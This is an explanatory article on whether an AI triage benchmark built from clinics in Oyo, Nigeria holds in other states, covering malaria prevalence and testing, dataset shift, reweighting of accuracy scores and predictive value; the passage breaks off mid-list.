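# Do clinical AI triage benchmarks hold in other regions? Disease prevalence, malaria transmission and testing across states

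## What a triage benchmark measures and why its home state matters

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A triage benchmark is a fixed set of patient cases with agreed urgency levels. Researchers give the cases to an AI system, often a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, and report how often its ratings match the agreed ones. The illnesses that cause fever vary a great deal from place to place, depending above all on how common malaria is, so a score on cases from one region may not hold in another.

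*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues), published in May 2026, takes its cases from clinics in Oyo, a state in south-western Nigeria. The paper warns that cases from this one state may not generalise to northern clinics, where malaria transmission and the pattern of disease differ. A health official considering an AI triage tool in Zamfara or Kebbi, far to the north, therefore cannot assume that the tool's Oyo score applies there.

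### The construction of IyàwóBench

Version 1.0 consists of 200 synthetic vignettes, or short written patient cases. They are based on 1,200 real patient encounters at 19 primary health centres, the local clinics where most Nigerians first use the health system. These centres had been using Iyawo, an AI platform that advises community health workers. Gabriel and colleagues extracted summary statistics from the platform's records: age distributions, ranges of vital signs, how often symptoms occur together, and how often malaria tests came back positive in each illness. A program then generated fictional patients from those statistics. This protects privacy, but the vignettes can reflect only the patterns those statistics captured.

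Each vignette gives the patient's age, sex, weight, vital signs, symptoms, malaria test result and pregnancy status, with some free-text notes. No field records the state or the month. The cases cover eight illnesses, and each case has one of three labels. REFER NOW means emergency referral within an hour, REFER TODAY means non-emergency referral the same day, and TREAT HERE means treatment at the clinic with a review at 24 hours.

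| Illness | Vignettes | Expected urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomplicated malaria | 47 | TREAT HERE |
| Bacterial meningitis | 30 | REFER NOW |
| Sepsis | 28 | REFER NOW or REFER TODAY |
| Typhoid fever | 25 | REFER TODAY |
| Severe malaria | 25 | REFER NOW |
| Pneumonia | 20 | REFER TODAY |
| Severe pneumonia | 15 | REFER NOW |
| Cerebral malaria | 10 | REFER NOW |

One author assigned all the labels using World Health Organization, sepsis and Nigerian treatment guidelines. No panel of physicians reviewed the labels, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation, so it is unknown how often a second clinician would have chosen a different triage level.

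### What the scores measure

Gabriel and colleagues tested six models with the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the expected label on 135 of the 200 vignettes (67.5%), Llama 4 Scout on 59.5%, Llama 3.3 70B on 43.0% and Llama 3.1 8B on 39.0%. Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B scored about 1% because they wrote out their reasoning without giving one of the three labels in a form the scoring program could read.

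Half of the vignettes are labelled REFER NOW, so a rule that sends every patient to hospital at once would score 50%, which is better than either Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B. A study outside Nigeria, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, also used an even split, with 25 emergencies among 50 vignettes. It reports that models reached 89.11% accuracy and advises readers to interpret that figure in light of the split.

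Accuracy also hides the direction of the errors. Under-triage means rating a patient below the correct level of urgency, which can delay care for a serious illness, as when a child with meningitis is sent home. Over-triage means rating a patient above the correct level, which crowds hospitals and uses up money and transport, as when a child with uncomplicated malaria is sent on a long journey to hospital. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a triage benchmark not tied to any one region, Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged less than any other model but over-triaged fairly often, and GPT-5-mini showed the opposite pattern.

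Reported error rates also depend on how researchers define an error. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, in some cases advising people with impending respiratory failure to be seen within 24 to 48 hours. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and suggests that the 2% may partly reflect a narrower definition that counted only errors that could cause harm.

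IyàwóBench defines safety narrowly, as the share of the 100 REFER NOW vignettes that a model did not rate TREAT HERE. All six models scored 100%. An emergency rated REFER TODAY counts as safe, and so does an unreadable answer, which is how Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B reached 100% while giving almost no usable ratings. The paper acknowledges that the perfect scores may partly reflect a tendency to escalate when in doubt. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026), a follow-up on the same 200 vignettes, separates this lenient measure from a strict one that accepts only REFER NOW. By the strict measure, Llama 3.1 8B identified 23% of emergencies.

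Both measures are forms of sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test or system catches. If 100 feverish children have malaria and a test is positive in 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. If another 100 feverish children do not have malaria and the test is negative in 80 of them, its specificity is 80%. Gabriel and Olawuyi measure specificity on the 40 TREAT HERE vignettes by counting how many a model kept at the clinic.

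The abstract of version 1 attributes the gap between the best and the worst readable model to "embedded WHO guidelines". But according to the paper's methods, every model received the same prompt, which named the guidelines, and none received a system prompt, so the comparison cannot show what embedding guidelines would add. Gabriel declares no financial tie to any model provider but discloses having founded the Iyawo platform, which runs on Claude Sonnet, the top-scoring model.

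The scores are now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30, 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the recommended replacement. The other five models ran on the hosting service Groq, and Groq's *Model Deprecation* lists July and August 2026 shutdown dates for four of them, at least for customers without an enterprise contract. Anyone choosing a tool today would have to rerun the vignettes on a current model, so the quality of the vignettes matters more than the published percentages.

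### Gaps and contradictions in the case list

The most consequential gap, shown in the table of illnesses, is that the only patients who can stay at the clinic are those with uncomplicated malaria. No vignette describes a child with a cold, an ear infection or a passing viral fever who tests negative for malaria and needs only simple care and a follow-up visit. The specificity figure therefore measures only how often a model correctly keeps patients with uncomplicated malaria at the clinic. A model that referred every patient with another kind of mild fever to hospital would lose no points.

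Recalculation cannot fix this. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a dataset for predicting heart failure that contains only men. Giving some of the men more weight will never make it resemble a population that includes women. Likewise, reweighting the benchmark's cases cannot add the mild non-malarial fevers it lacks.

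The labels in the table also do not match the paper's totals. The table marks all 47 cases of uncomplicated malaria TREAT HERE, but the paper's totals are 100 REFER NOW, 60 REFER TODAY and 40 TREAT HERE, so seven malaria cases must have a different label. The totals match if those seven are REFER TODAY and the sepsis cases split into 20 REFER NOW and 8 REFER TODAY, but other splits would also fit. The dataset is public, and users should count the labels before calculating anything by illness.

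The case mix is a harder problem. It is the share of each illness and urgency level among a clinic's patients or a benchmark's cases. A clinic where 60 of every 100 feverish patients have malaria has a different case mix from one where 10 do. In version 1, Gabriel and colleagues present the distribution of vignettes, half of them emergencies, as the "observed case mix" of the Oyo deployment. In version 2, Gabriel and Olawuyi write that the same 200 vignettes over-represent high-acuity cases to stress-test safety.

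The second account is much easier to believe. Bacterial meningitis makes up 15% of the vignettes. If that were its true share of the 1,200 encounters, the 19 clinics would have seen 180 patients with meningitis, or nine to ten each, in about two weeks, according to the dates in version 1. It seems safest to treat the mix as a design choice. The choice is reasonable, because a benchmark with two or three emergencies could hardly test whether a model catches them. However, the overall accuracy of 67.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would have been right in an Oyo clinic, let alone one in Zamfara.

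The two papers also give different dates for the encounters: April 14 to 28, 2026 in version 1, and January to March in version 2. Malaria cases rise with the rains, so the dates affect how many patients had it. Neither period includes the height of Oyo's rainy season, and the vignettes don't include the month, so a user cannot correct for the season.

The choice of cases changed results substantially in at least one direct comparison. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compared standard clinician-written vignettes with cases sampled from online platforms where patients describe their own symptoms. On the patients' descriptions, the odds of a correct answer were 1.5 to 2 times as high, errors leaned further towards over-triage, and the ranking of the best apps and language models changed. This shows that a ranking can depend on the case set, but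 the study compared kinds of vignette, not regions, so it does not show how results would change between Oyo and Zamfara. Developers with access to better records can tie their cases to a known population from the start. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, for example, starts from the standardised assessments that Germany's medical on-call service records at first contact.

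### Malaria transmission and malaria tests

Transmission intensity is how often people in an area become infected with malaria. A small child in a high-intensity area may have several infections a year. The lower the intensity, the more likely it is that a fever has another cause. Oladimeji (2026), in *Nigeria's Malaria Burden Is Uneven*, attributes the differences within the country to climate, rainfall, mosquito ecology and access to health services, among other factors. Surveys usually estimate intensity from the share of young children who carry the parasite. That share, measured by rapid test, was 22.8% in Oyo, 47.8% in Kebbi and 63.9% in Zamfara, according to the National Malaria Elimination Programme's *Nigeria Malaria Indicator Survey (NMIS) Key Indicators 2025* (2026).

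Such figures depend on the kind of test used. A rapid diagnostic test (RDT) detects malaria proteins in a drop of finger-prick blood and can stay positive for weeks after the infection has cleared. In microscopy, a technician looks for the parasites themselves. A girl who finished malaria treatment two weeks ago and now has pneumonia may well test positive by RDT and negative by microscopy. Nationally, the National Malaria Elimination Programme found 35.1% of young children positive by RDT and 15.2% by microscopy.

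Even a correct positive RDT result does not establish why a child is ill. Many children in high-transmission areas carry malaria parasites without feeling sick, and another infection can cause their fever. Fever that malaria has caused is called malaria-attributable fever. The distinction matters for the benchmark because its vignettes include the RDT result. The more children carry the parasite, the weaker a positive test is as evidence that malaria caused the fever.

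### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it handles in use. In triage, the patient's illness *D*, the findings *X* that the health worker records, and the correct urgency level *T* can each vary between states in different ways. The terms below follow *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), which calls concept shift "annotation shift".

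**Prevalence shift**, also called label shift, is a change in the share of cases due to each illness, P(*D*), while the way each illness presents, P(*X* | *D*), stays the same. For example, malaria might cause 20% of fevers at one clinic and 60% at another, while causing the same symptoms at both.

**Manifestation shift** is a change in P(*X* | *D*), meaning that the same illness produces different findings. A child who has had malaria many times may have only a slight fever, while a child with a first infection may become severely ill.

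**Concept shift** is a change in P(*T* | *X*), meaning that the same findings call for a different decision. A feverish child with a headache and a negative RDT might safely stay at the clinic in an ordinary week but need same-day referral during a meningitis outbreak.

These types of shift can overlap. Suppose a set of findings is twice as common in malaria as in other fevers. By Bayes' rule, where malaria causes 20% of fevers, a patient with those findings has malaria with probability (2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 33%. Where it causes 60%, the probability is 75%. The change in prevalence therefore also causes a concept shift if the right decision depends on the most likely illness, but not if it depends on danger signs that require referral whatever the cause. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that several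 components change at once more often than not.

Each kind of shift needs a different check. For prevalence shift, published disease figures may be enough to reweight the benchmark score, which means recalculating it as if the case mix were that of another place. Reweighting works when the new shares are known and every illness is present in the original cases. Castro and colleagues conclude that nobody can correct for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the illness differs. The remaining check is external validation, which means testing the system on patients from places or periods not used to build it. For concept shift, clinicians who know the new state need to review the labels and change those that are wrong there.

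Using the wrong remedy can waste months. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the staff try reweighting and see little improvement. The hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the equipment. A sensible order for the official in Zamfara, from cheapest to most expensive, is to use existing surveys to compare fevers in the two states, recalculate whatever the vignettes allow, ask local clinicians to review the labels, and only then pay for a test on new patients.

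## Describing how fevers differ between the two states

Before anyone recalculates a score or pays for a new test, they need a written description of how fevers in the new state differ from fevers in Oyo. For malaria, the best starting point is the 2025 Nigeria Malaria Indicator Survey, which covered 20,312 households between August and November 2025 and tested children aged 6 to 59 months by both RDT and microscopy. The table gives the National Malaria Elimination Programme's results for seven states, with the ratio between the two tests added.

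| State | Zone | Positive by RDT | Positive by microscopy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | South West | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.6 |
| Plateau | North Central | 13.5% | 2.8% | 4.8 |
| Oyo | South West | 22.8% | 12.2% | 1.9 |
| Kano | North West | 36.8% | 18.3% | 2.0 |
| Kebbi | North West | 47.8% | 18.4% | 2.6 |
| Zamfara | North West | 63.9% | 29.0% | 2.2 |
| Ebonyi | South East | 67.7% | 31.2% | 2.2 |

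State figures do not follow the north-to-south gradient seen in the zone averages, where 41.2% of young children were positive by RDT in the North West and 20.2% in the South West. Ebonyi, in the south-east, has the highest figure in the country, and Plateau, in the north-central zone, has the second lowest after Lagos. Borno, in the far north-east, had 18.8%, lower than Oyo. IyàwóBench's warning about northern clinics is therefore too broad to act on. A developer taking a tool from Oyo to Borno would find slightly less malaria among young children, while one taking it to Zamfara would find almost three times as much.

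### Why the two malaria tests disagree

The choice of test affects the comparison. Kano and Kebbi are level by microscopy but 11 percentage points apart by RDT.

An RDT can stay positive after the parasites have gone, so the RDT figure also includes children who have recently recovered. The gap between the RDT and microscopy figures is roughly the size of that group, and it need not rise in proportion to the number of current infections. The gap is almost identical in Oyo (10.6 points) and Plateau (10.7 points), but the microscopy figure is 12.2% in Oyo and 2.8% in Plateau. The RDT figure is therefore 1.9 times the microscopy figure in Oyo and 4.8 times in Plateau.

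The gap can widen because many children have recently taken effective treatment, because many have infections too light to see on a slide, or because technicians missed parasites. The published figures cannot separate these causes.

Lagos is the exception, because microscopy found more infections there than the RDT did. This may be because the survey's RDT detects only *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes most malaria in Africa, while a technician can see other species too. A few misread slides would have the same effect where hardly anyone has malaria. The difference could also be chance. In the 2021 round of the survey, 96% of 11,097 eligible children gave blood, according to The DHS Program's *2021 Malaria Indicator Survey Fact Sheet*, or just under 300 per state on average. If the 2025 teams tested a similar number, about four children in Lagos were positive by RDT and seven or eight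 by microscopy.

The RDT figure is usually more useful for a triage benchmark, since health workers will have an RDT result. Microscopy is better for comparing years because the long national series uses it.

### From a household survey to a clinic's patients

Both figures come from surveys that test the children in sampled households, and most of those children are well. The figures don't measure the share of clinic patients who have malaria, because clinics see people who feel ill and have decided to come.

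Age is the most obvious difference. The survey covers children under five, while a primary health centre also treats schoolchildren, adults and pregnant women.

Season also matters. The survey teams worked during and just after the rains, but the IyàwóBench encounters fell outside those months, so even Oyo's own survey figure does not describe the patients the Oyo benchmark is based on. National treatment counts give a rough idea of the seasonal swing. About 7.1 million people received the standard malaria drugs in the first quarter of 2025 and 9.0 million in the third, a rise of 27%, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria records over 24 million malaria cases in first nine months*. Some of that rise may come from better reporting. But the national total combines regions with different rainy seasons, so the swing in a single northern state with one short rainy season could well be larger.

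In the 2025 survey, parents sought care for 58.7% of children who had a fever in the previous two weeks. The share ranged from 51.2% in the South West to 69.3% in North Central. These figures include advice or treatment from shops, markets and travelling drug sellers, so fewer children reached a clinic. Only 18.1% of the children with a fever had blood taken for a test.

Treatment before the visit also changes the mix of fevers at a clinic. Suppose that in one month, 40 children in a village have fevers from malaria and 60 have fevers from other infections. Many parents buy malaria drugs from a shop and go to the clinic only if the fever persists. If 10 of the children with malaria and 30 of the others reach the clinic, malaria causes 25% of the clinic's fevers but 40% of the village's. In the next village, which has the same mix of fevers but no drug shop, half of each group goes to the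 clinic, so malaria causes 40% of the clinic's fevers. A household survey could find the same share of children carrying parasites in both villages.

The official in Kebbi or Zamfara therefore needs clinic registers as well as the survey. A sample of 400 consecutive fever visits would estimate the share of patients with a positive RDT to within about five percentage points, or somewhat more if the visits come from only a few clinics. Separate samples from the rains and the dry season would be worthwhile. Registers are much less reliable for other diagnoses, because most primary health centres can test for little besides malaria, so an entry such as "respiratory infection" records a health worker's judgement.

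### How quickly the malaria figures go out of date

Microscopy found malaria parasites in 42% of young Nigerian children in 2010, 22% in 2021 and 15.2% in 2025. In Kogi, a state in the middle of the country, prevalence fell from 16% in 2021 to 8.9% in 2025. Kogi's 2021 figure is above Oyo's current prevalence and its 2025 figure is below it, so a developer using the older figure would rank the two states in the wrong order.

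The national fall is too large to be chance, but Kogi's is less certain. With about 300 children tested in each round, the margin of error on the difference is about five points either way, and more after allowing for infections clustering in villages. Kogi's seven-point fall is probably real, but the true fall could easily have been three points or eleven. The fieldwork months of both rounds are also worth checking before treating any difference as a trend, because a survey that starts earlier in the rains will measure a different amount of malaria.

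Seasonal malaria chemoprevention, in which health workers give young children preventive drugs during the peak malaria months, further complicates the comparison. By 2023, according to Oladimeji, Nigeria had expanded the programme from 217 local government areas (districts within states) in nine states to 412 in 21 states. It covers northern states, the capital territory and, unusually for a southern state, Oyo.

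The drugs protect roughly the age group that the survey tests, during some of the months when the survey takes place. A state can therefore have a low survey figure while its eight-year-olds, who receive no drugs, catch malaria nearly as often as before. RDTs also still detect infections after the drugs have cleared them, which may be one reason the two tests differ so much in some states. The protection is temporary. Oladimeji describes disruptions to donor support, and if a state skips a season's campaign, its clinics could see many more small children with malaria that year. The 412 areas are just over half of Nigeria's 774, so neighbouring districts may differ too.

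### Other illnesses that a triage tool must not miss

Malaria dominates the statistics, but the worst triage errors are likely to involve rarer illnesses. The Nigeria Centre for Disease Control and Prevention (NCDC) publishes counts for most of these rarer illnesses. The counts are a fairly reliable guide to where an illness is concentrated, but much less reliable for estimating how many people have it.

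Bacterial meningitis is mainly a danger in the northern belt. The newspaper Leadership reported that NCDC had counted 1,858 suspected cases partway through the 2024/25 season. Kebbi had 881, Sokoto 303 and Katsina 158. Oyo had 23, although it has more people than Kebbi. Gwandu, a single local government area in Kebbi, had 313. According to *November-May Nigeria’s peak meningitis season* (Abubakar, 2025), the season runs from November to May, so it falls largely outside the rains that bring malaria.

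Kebbi, Sokoto and Katsina are among the ten worst-hit states on that list, but Zamfara, which borders all three, is not. Zamfara may have been hit less hard that year, or its clinics may have reported poorly, so the missing figure should not reassure officials there.

The ranking of states can also change within weeks. Yobe had 109 suspected cases in the same count. Later that season it had more than 1,000, according to an NCDC official quoted in Arise News' *Meningitis cases are not increasing*. Totals vary between years too. NCDC's *Weekly Epidemiological Report* (2026) lists 1,636 suspected cases and 105 deaths from January to 5 July 2026, compared with 4,473 cases and 310 deaths in the same period of 2025.

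It is unknown how many of those patients had meningitis, because NCDC lists no laboratory-confirmed case for 2026. WHO's *Meningitis Bulletin 2026* (2026) leaves Nigeria's row blank in its laboratory table, while neighbouring Niger tested 1,544 samples of spinal fluid. WHO also reports fewer suspected cases in Nigeria than NCDC does, at 1,390. Its count ends one week earlier, but that week accounts for only four of NCDC's cases.

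Lassa fever, a viral illness caught mainly from food or household items contaminated by rats, has a different geographic distribution. Nigeria had 1,226 confirmed cases in 2026 by mid-November, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Records 43 Confirmed Cases in Two Weeks* (2026). Ondo in the south-west had 37% of them and Bauchi in the north-east 24%, followed by Taraba, Edo and Benue, according to allAfrica's *High Treatment Costs of Concern As Infections Rise for Two Consecutive Weeks* (2026). The median age of confirmed patients was 30, so a profile built only on data about small children would miss most of them. Of the confirmed patients, 22.7% died.

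Early Lassa fever causes fever, weakness and headache, so it is easy to mistake for malaria, which endangers health workers as well as patients. Fifteen health workers caught Lassa fever in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Arise News' *Nigeria Records 70 Lassa Fever Deaths So Far In 2026* (2026). Like meningitis, Lassa fever peaks in the dry season.

IyàwóBench has no Lassa vignette, which is a gap even for its home state, Oyo. NCDC's *Lassa Fever Situation Report* (2026) for the week of 27 April records that Oyo had activated its emergency response to the disease. The last of the benchmark's patient encounters took place that week, according to the dates in the first paper.

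Cholera causes diarrhoea more than fever, but patients come to the same clinics and can die of dehydration within hours. By mid-July 2026 Nigeria had 44,129 suspected cases, more than 97% of them in Borno, according to IFRC's *Nigeria* (2026), a funding document from the international Red Cross federation. Plateau had a separate outbreak, with 441 suspected cases and 14 deaths since June, according to allAfrica's *Plateau Records 441 Suspected Cholera Cases, 14 Deaths As Govt Intensifies Response* (2026). Both states have less malaria than Oyo, but a triage tool used there could still have to handle many emergencies.

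The cholera totals are unreliable. Subtracting the latest weekly figures from IFRC's total leaves about 34,000 cases by 5 July, but NCDC's weekly report for that date lists 1,670, even though IFRC cites NCDC as its source. The death counts also conflict. IFRC reports more than 600 deaths nationally by 17 July, most of them in Borno. *Nigeria's Borno State is wrestling its worst cholera outbreak in two decades* (Bolaji, 2026) reports 235 for Borno a month later. An official can safely conclude from these figures only that Borno had an enormous outbreak.

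Diphtheria, a throat infection that can block the airway, also belongs on the list. NCDC had recorded 8,604 confirmed cases by 5 July 2026, far more than for Lassa fever. Most were in a few states, particularly Kano, Borno and Bauchi, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria records 10,000 diphtheria cases, 65,000 cholera infections in 2026* (2026).

The official figures for yellow fever and typhoid are of little help in comparing states. NCDC lists 683 suspected cases of yellow fever by the same date but only four confirmed, too few to rank states by. Typhoid does not appear in the weekly report, although it accounts for 25 of the 200 vignettes in IyàwóBench. Confirming typhoid usually takes a blood culture, which few primary health centres can do. The cheaper Widal test often gives false positives, so a clinic may record many typhoid cases because it uses that test often.

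### A one-page state profile

The profile below compares Oyo with Kebbi. Each entry should give its dates, because figures from April of one year and September of another may differ for reasons other than geography. If the clinics that will use the tool are in only a few local government areas, figures for those areas are better than state averages. The first place to ask for them is the National Malaria Data Repository, which Nigeria launched in 2020 to bring its scattered malaria data together. If a figure does not exist, the entry should read "unknown", because a blank is easily mistaken for a zero.

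| Data to collect | Source | Oyo and Kebbi | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young children carrying malaria, by both tests | National Malaria Elimination Programme, 2025 survey | Oyo 22.8% by RDT, 12.2% by microscopy; Kebbi 47.8% and 18.4% | Good for large differences. Allow at least five points either way, and remember that it covers only August to November |
| Chemoprevention: which areas, months and ages | State malaria programme | Both states take part; ask for the list of areas | Good for where campaigns ran, less so for how many children took every dose |
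| Feverish children whose parents sought care, and who had a blood test | The same survey, by zone | South West 51.2% and 17.4%; North West 55.9% and 17.9% | Fair. It relies on parents' memory, includes shops and gives no state figures |
| Fever patients by age, month and RDT result | Clinic registers; National Malaria Data Repository | Unknown until someone counts | Good for RDT results if the registers are complete, poor for other diagnoses. Routine and private-sector data have gaps |
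| Meningitis | NCDC and WHO reports | 23 and 881 suspected cases, part of the 2024/25 season | Good for place and season, poor for totals. Use several years |
| Lassa fever | NCDC's weekly Lassa reports | Oyo activated an emergency response in 2026; Kebbi is outside the five worst-hit states | Good where clinics send samples. A zero may mean that nobody tested |
| Cholera and diphtheria | NCDC reports, checked with the state epidemiologist | Unknown; ask each state | Cholera totals conflict twentyfold. Diphtheria has many laboratory confirmations |
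| Yellow fever | State epidemiologist | Unknown | Poor. Very few suspected cases have laboratory confirmation |
| Typhoid | Blood cultures from the nearest large hospital | Unknown | Poor. Hospital patients are sicker than clinic patients, and clinic diagnoses are unreliable |

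## Recalculating a benchmark score for another state's case mix

An official who has a state profile can calculate how much the difference in case mix alone would change a tool's score. This takes a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't require running the model again.

### The reweighting rule

Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with fever, 90 of them mild and 10 serious. A model triages 80% of the mild patients correctly and 50% of the serious ones. It is right 72 times among the mild patients and 5 times among the serious ones, so its overall accuracy is 77%. At a clinic with 50 mild and 50 serious patients, the same model would be right 40 + 25 = 65 times. Overall accuracy is always the sum, over the categories of patient, of each category's share multiplied by the accuracy within it:

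accuracy = *q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here *q* is a category's share of the patients and *a* is the model's accuracy in that category on the benchmark. Replacing the benchmark's shares with a new state's, while keeping the same values of *a*, gives an estimate of the score in that state.

Recalculating the score works only under pure prevalence shift, when the states differ only in how common each illness is. A model's output depends on a patient's findings, so if malaria produces the same findings in Kebbi as in Oyo, the model will make the same mistakes on malaria patients equally often in both states, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. The correct decision for those findings must also stay the same. Neither condition is certain to hold between two states, and the recalculation cannot test them.

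Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. Their version of the rule also adjusts the model's probabilities to the new prevalence before scoring, so it estimates what a retuned model could achieve. The models in IyàwóBench return only a label, with no probability to adjust, so the simple rule is the right one.

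### Three models at an ordinary clinic

The second IyàwóBench paper gives enough detail to work out how many errors of nearly every type each model made. These are the counts for the three models Gabriel and Olawuyi tested on the 200 vignettes.

| Correct level | Model's answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFER NOW (100) | REFER NOW | 100 | 100 | 23 |
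| | REFER TODAY | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| REFER TODAY (60) | REFER NOW | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| | REFER TODAY | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| | TREAT HERE | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| TREAT HERE (40) | Either referral | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| | TREAT HERE | 21 | 31 | 38 |

Gabriel and Olawuyi also assign each model a failure mode, but these labels do not always fit the paper's definitions, so the counts are a safer guide. They list Llama 3.3 70B under "systematic downgrade bias", which applies only to models that recognise fewer than half of the emergencies, although it recognised all 100.

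Now take a more ordinary clinic, where 2% of feverish patients need emergency referral, 8% need referral the same day and 90% can stay. These shares are only illustrative. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rule gives

0.02 × 100/100 + 0.08 × 5/60 + 0.90 × 21/40 = 0.50

| Case mix | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (50%, 30%, 20%) | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| Illustrative clinic (2%, 8%, 90%) | 50% | 72% | 90% |

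Llama 3.1 8B moves from last place to first, although it under-triages 77 of every 100 emergencies. Emergencies are so rare at this clinic that those errors lower the model's score by only 1.5 percentage points. A rule that sent nobody to hospital would also score 90%.

A less extreme mix can also change the ranking. If emergencies and same-day referrals stay in the benchmark's ratio of five to three, Llama 3.1 8B overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 once mild cases exceed 43% of patients, and Llama 3.3 70B once they exceed 65%.

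A single accuracy figure therefore depends on both how the model behaves and which patients are in the test. Developers should publish the accuracy and the direction of errors for each category. Officials in Kebbi and Zamfara could then recalculate the score using each category's share of cases in their own state, which they can't do from the 63% figure alone.

The error rates also depend on the prompt and the scoring program. On the same 200 vignettes, Gabriel and colleagues reported 43% accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B in the first paper and 68% in the second. Between the papers, they changed the prompt, the program that reads the answers and some of the model's settings. The 25-point difference is larger than many differences between models. An official should recalculate only from error rates measured with the prompt that the clinics will use.

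### From accuracy to referrals

Health workers and hospitals will notice referrals more than accuracy. Suppose the clinic sees 50 feverish patients a day. On average, one is an emergency, four need same-day referral and 45 have mild illness. The table applies the benchmark's error rates to these patients.

| Average per day | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild patients referred | 21 | 10 | 2 |
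| Same-day patients kept at the clinic | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Emergencies rated REFER TODAY | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Share of referrals that were necessary | 18% | 26% | 58% |

Over 100 days, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would send more than 2,100 mild patients to hospital unnecessarily. Llama 3.1 8B would send about 225, but it would delay 77 emergencies and keep 193 patients who needed same-day referral. Choosing between them requires judging how much worse one error is than another.

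The bottom row of the table is the positive predictive value of a referral, meaning the share of referred patients who needed one. By Bayes' rule,

positive predictive value = *sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

where *q* is the share of patients who need referral, *s* is the share of those whom the model refers, and *f* is the share of the other patients whom it refers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at this clinic, *q* is 10%, *s* is 94.7% and *f* is 47.5%, which gives 18%. On the benchmark itself, 156 of the model's 175 referrals were necessary, or 89%. A health worker who had read the benchmark paper might trust a referral far more than it deserved.

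The opposite happens with patients whom the model keeps at the clinic. On the benchmark, 43% of the patients Llama 3.1 8B kept should have gone to hospital, compared with 4% at the illustrative clinic. The percentage is lower because patients who need same-day referral are a small group among many mild cases, not because the model is safer. It still keeps 29 of every 60 patients who need same-day referral.

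Predictive value fell similarly in a medical imaging competition that used real patient data. The competition concerned Barrett's oesophagus, in which acid reflux changes the lining of the gullet and raises the risk of cancer. Doctors inspect these patients regularly with a camera, and nearly everything they see is free of cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, called RARE25. The organisers released 2,937 images without visible cancer or precancer and 158 with it, from two Dutch hospitals. They then tested the final systems of eleven teams from seven countries on a hidden set of 23,176 normal and 3,232 abnormal images from 12 hospitals.

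About one in eight of the hidden images was abnormal, far more than doctors see in practice, so the organisers also drew 1,000 samples with 100 normal images for every abnormal one. They set each system's threshold to catch 90% of the abnormal images and measured what share of its alarms were correct. The best team's figure was 32% on the full set and 3.5% at the realistic ratio, where no team reached 4%.

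Bayes' rule predicts this fall. A positive predictive value of 32% on the full set means that the best system flagged about 27% of the normal images. With 100 normal images for each abnormal one, the expected value is 0.9 / (0.9 + 26.7), or 3.3%. The observed figure is close to this because the organisers reused the same images and changed only the mix. The match confirms the arithmetic but cannot show that a hospital elsewhere would have the same error rates. Different teams led on the full set and at the realistic ratio when ranked by the area under the precision-recall curve, a common summary measure.

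### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes a score more relevant but less precise. In the illustrative clinic, mild cases are 90% of patients but 20% of the vignettes, so each TREAT HERE vignette counts 4.5 times. Each REFER TODAY vignette counts 0.27 times and each REFER NOW vignette 0.04 times. The 40 TREAT HERE vignettes therefore carry 90% of the weight in the reweighted score.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. If *w* is the weight of each vignette, it is

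(sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²) = 200² / 814 = 49

The 200 vignettes therefore provide about as much information as 49 vignettes with the clinic's own case mix. Reweighting increases the margin of error for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from about 7 percentage points either way to about 14. Its recalculated accuracy is 50%, but its true accuracy at the clinic could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

Lipton and colleagues recommend equal numbers in every category when a developer cannot know the future case mix. With roughly 67 vignettes at each urgency level, the effective sample size for this clinic would be 81. Adding 160 TREAT HERE vignettes to the existing 200 would raise the effective sample size to about 240, because most of the clinic's patients are in that category.

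### Illnesses that the benchmark leaves out

Those extra vignettes should include mild non-malarial fevers, which the benchmark lacks. The benchmark gives no error rate for these fevers, so the calculation above implicitly treated every mild patient as a malaria patient.

An official can at least work out how much this matters. Suppose that uncomplicated malaria accounts for 40% of the clinic's patients and other mild fevers for 50%. The model might triage all of the other mild fevers correctly, or none of them. Overall accuracy then lies somewhere in these ranges:

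- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 24% to 74%
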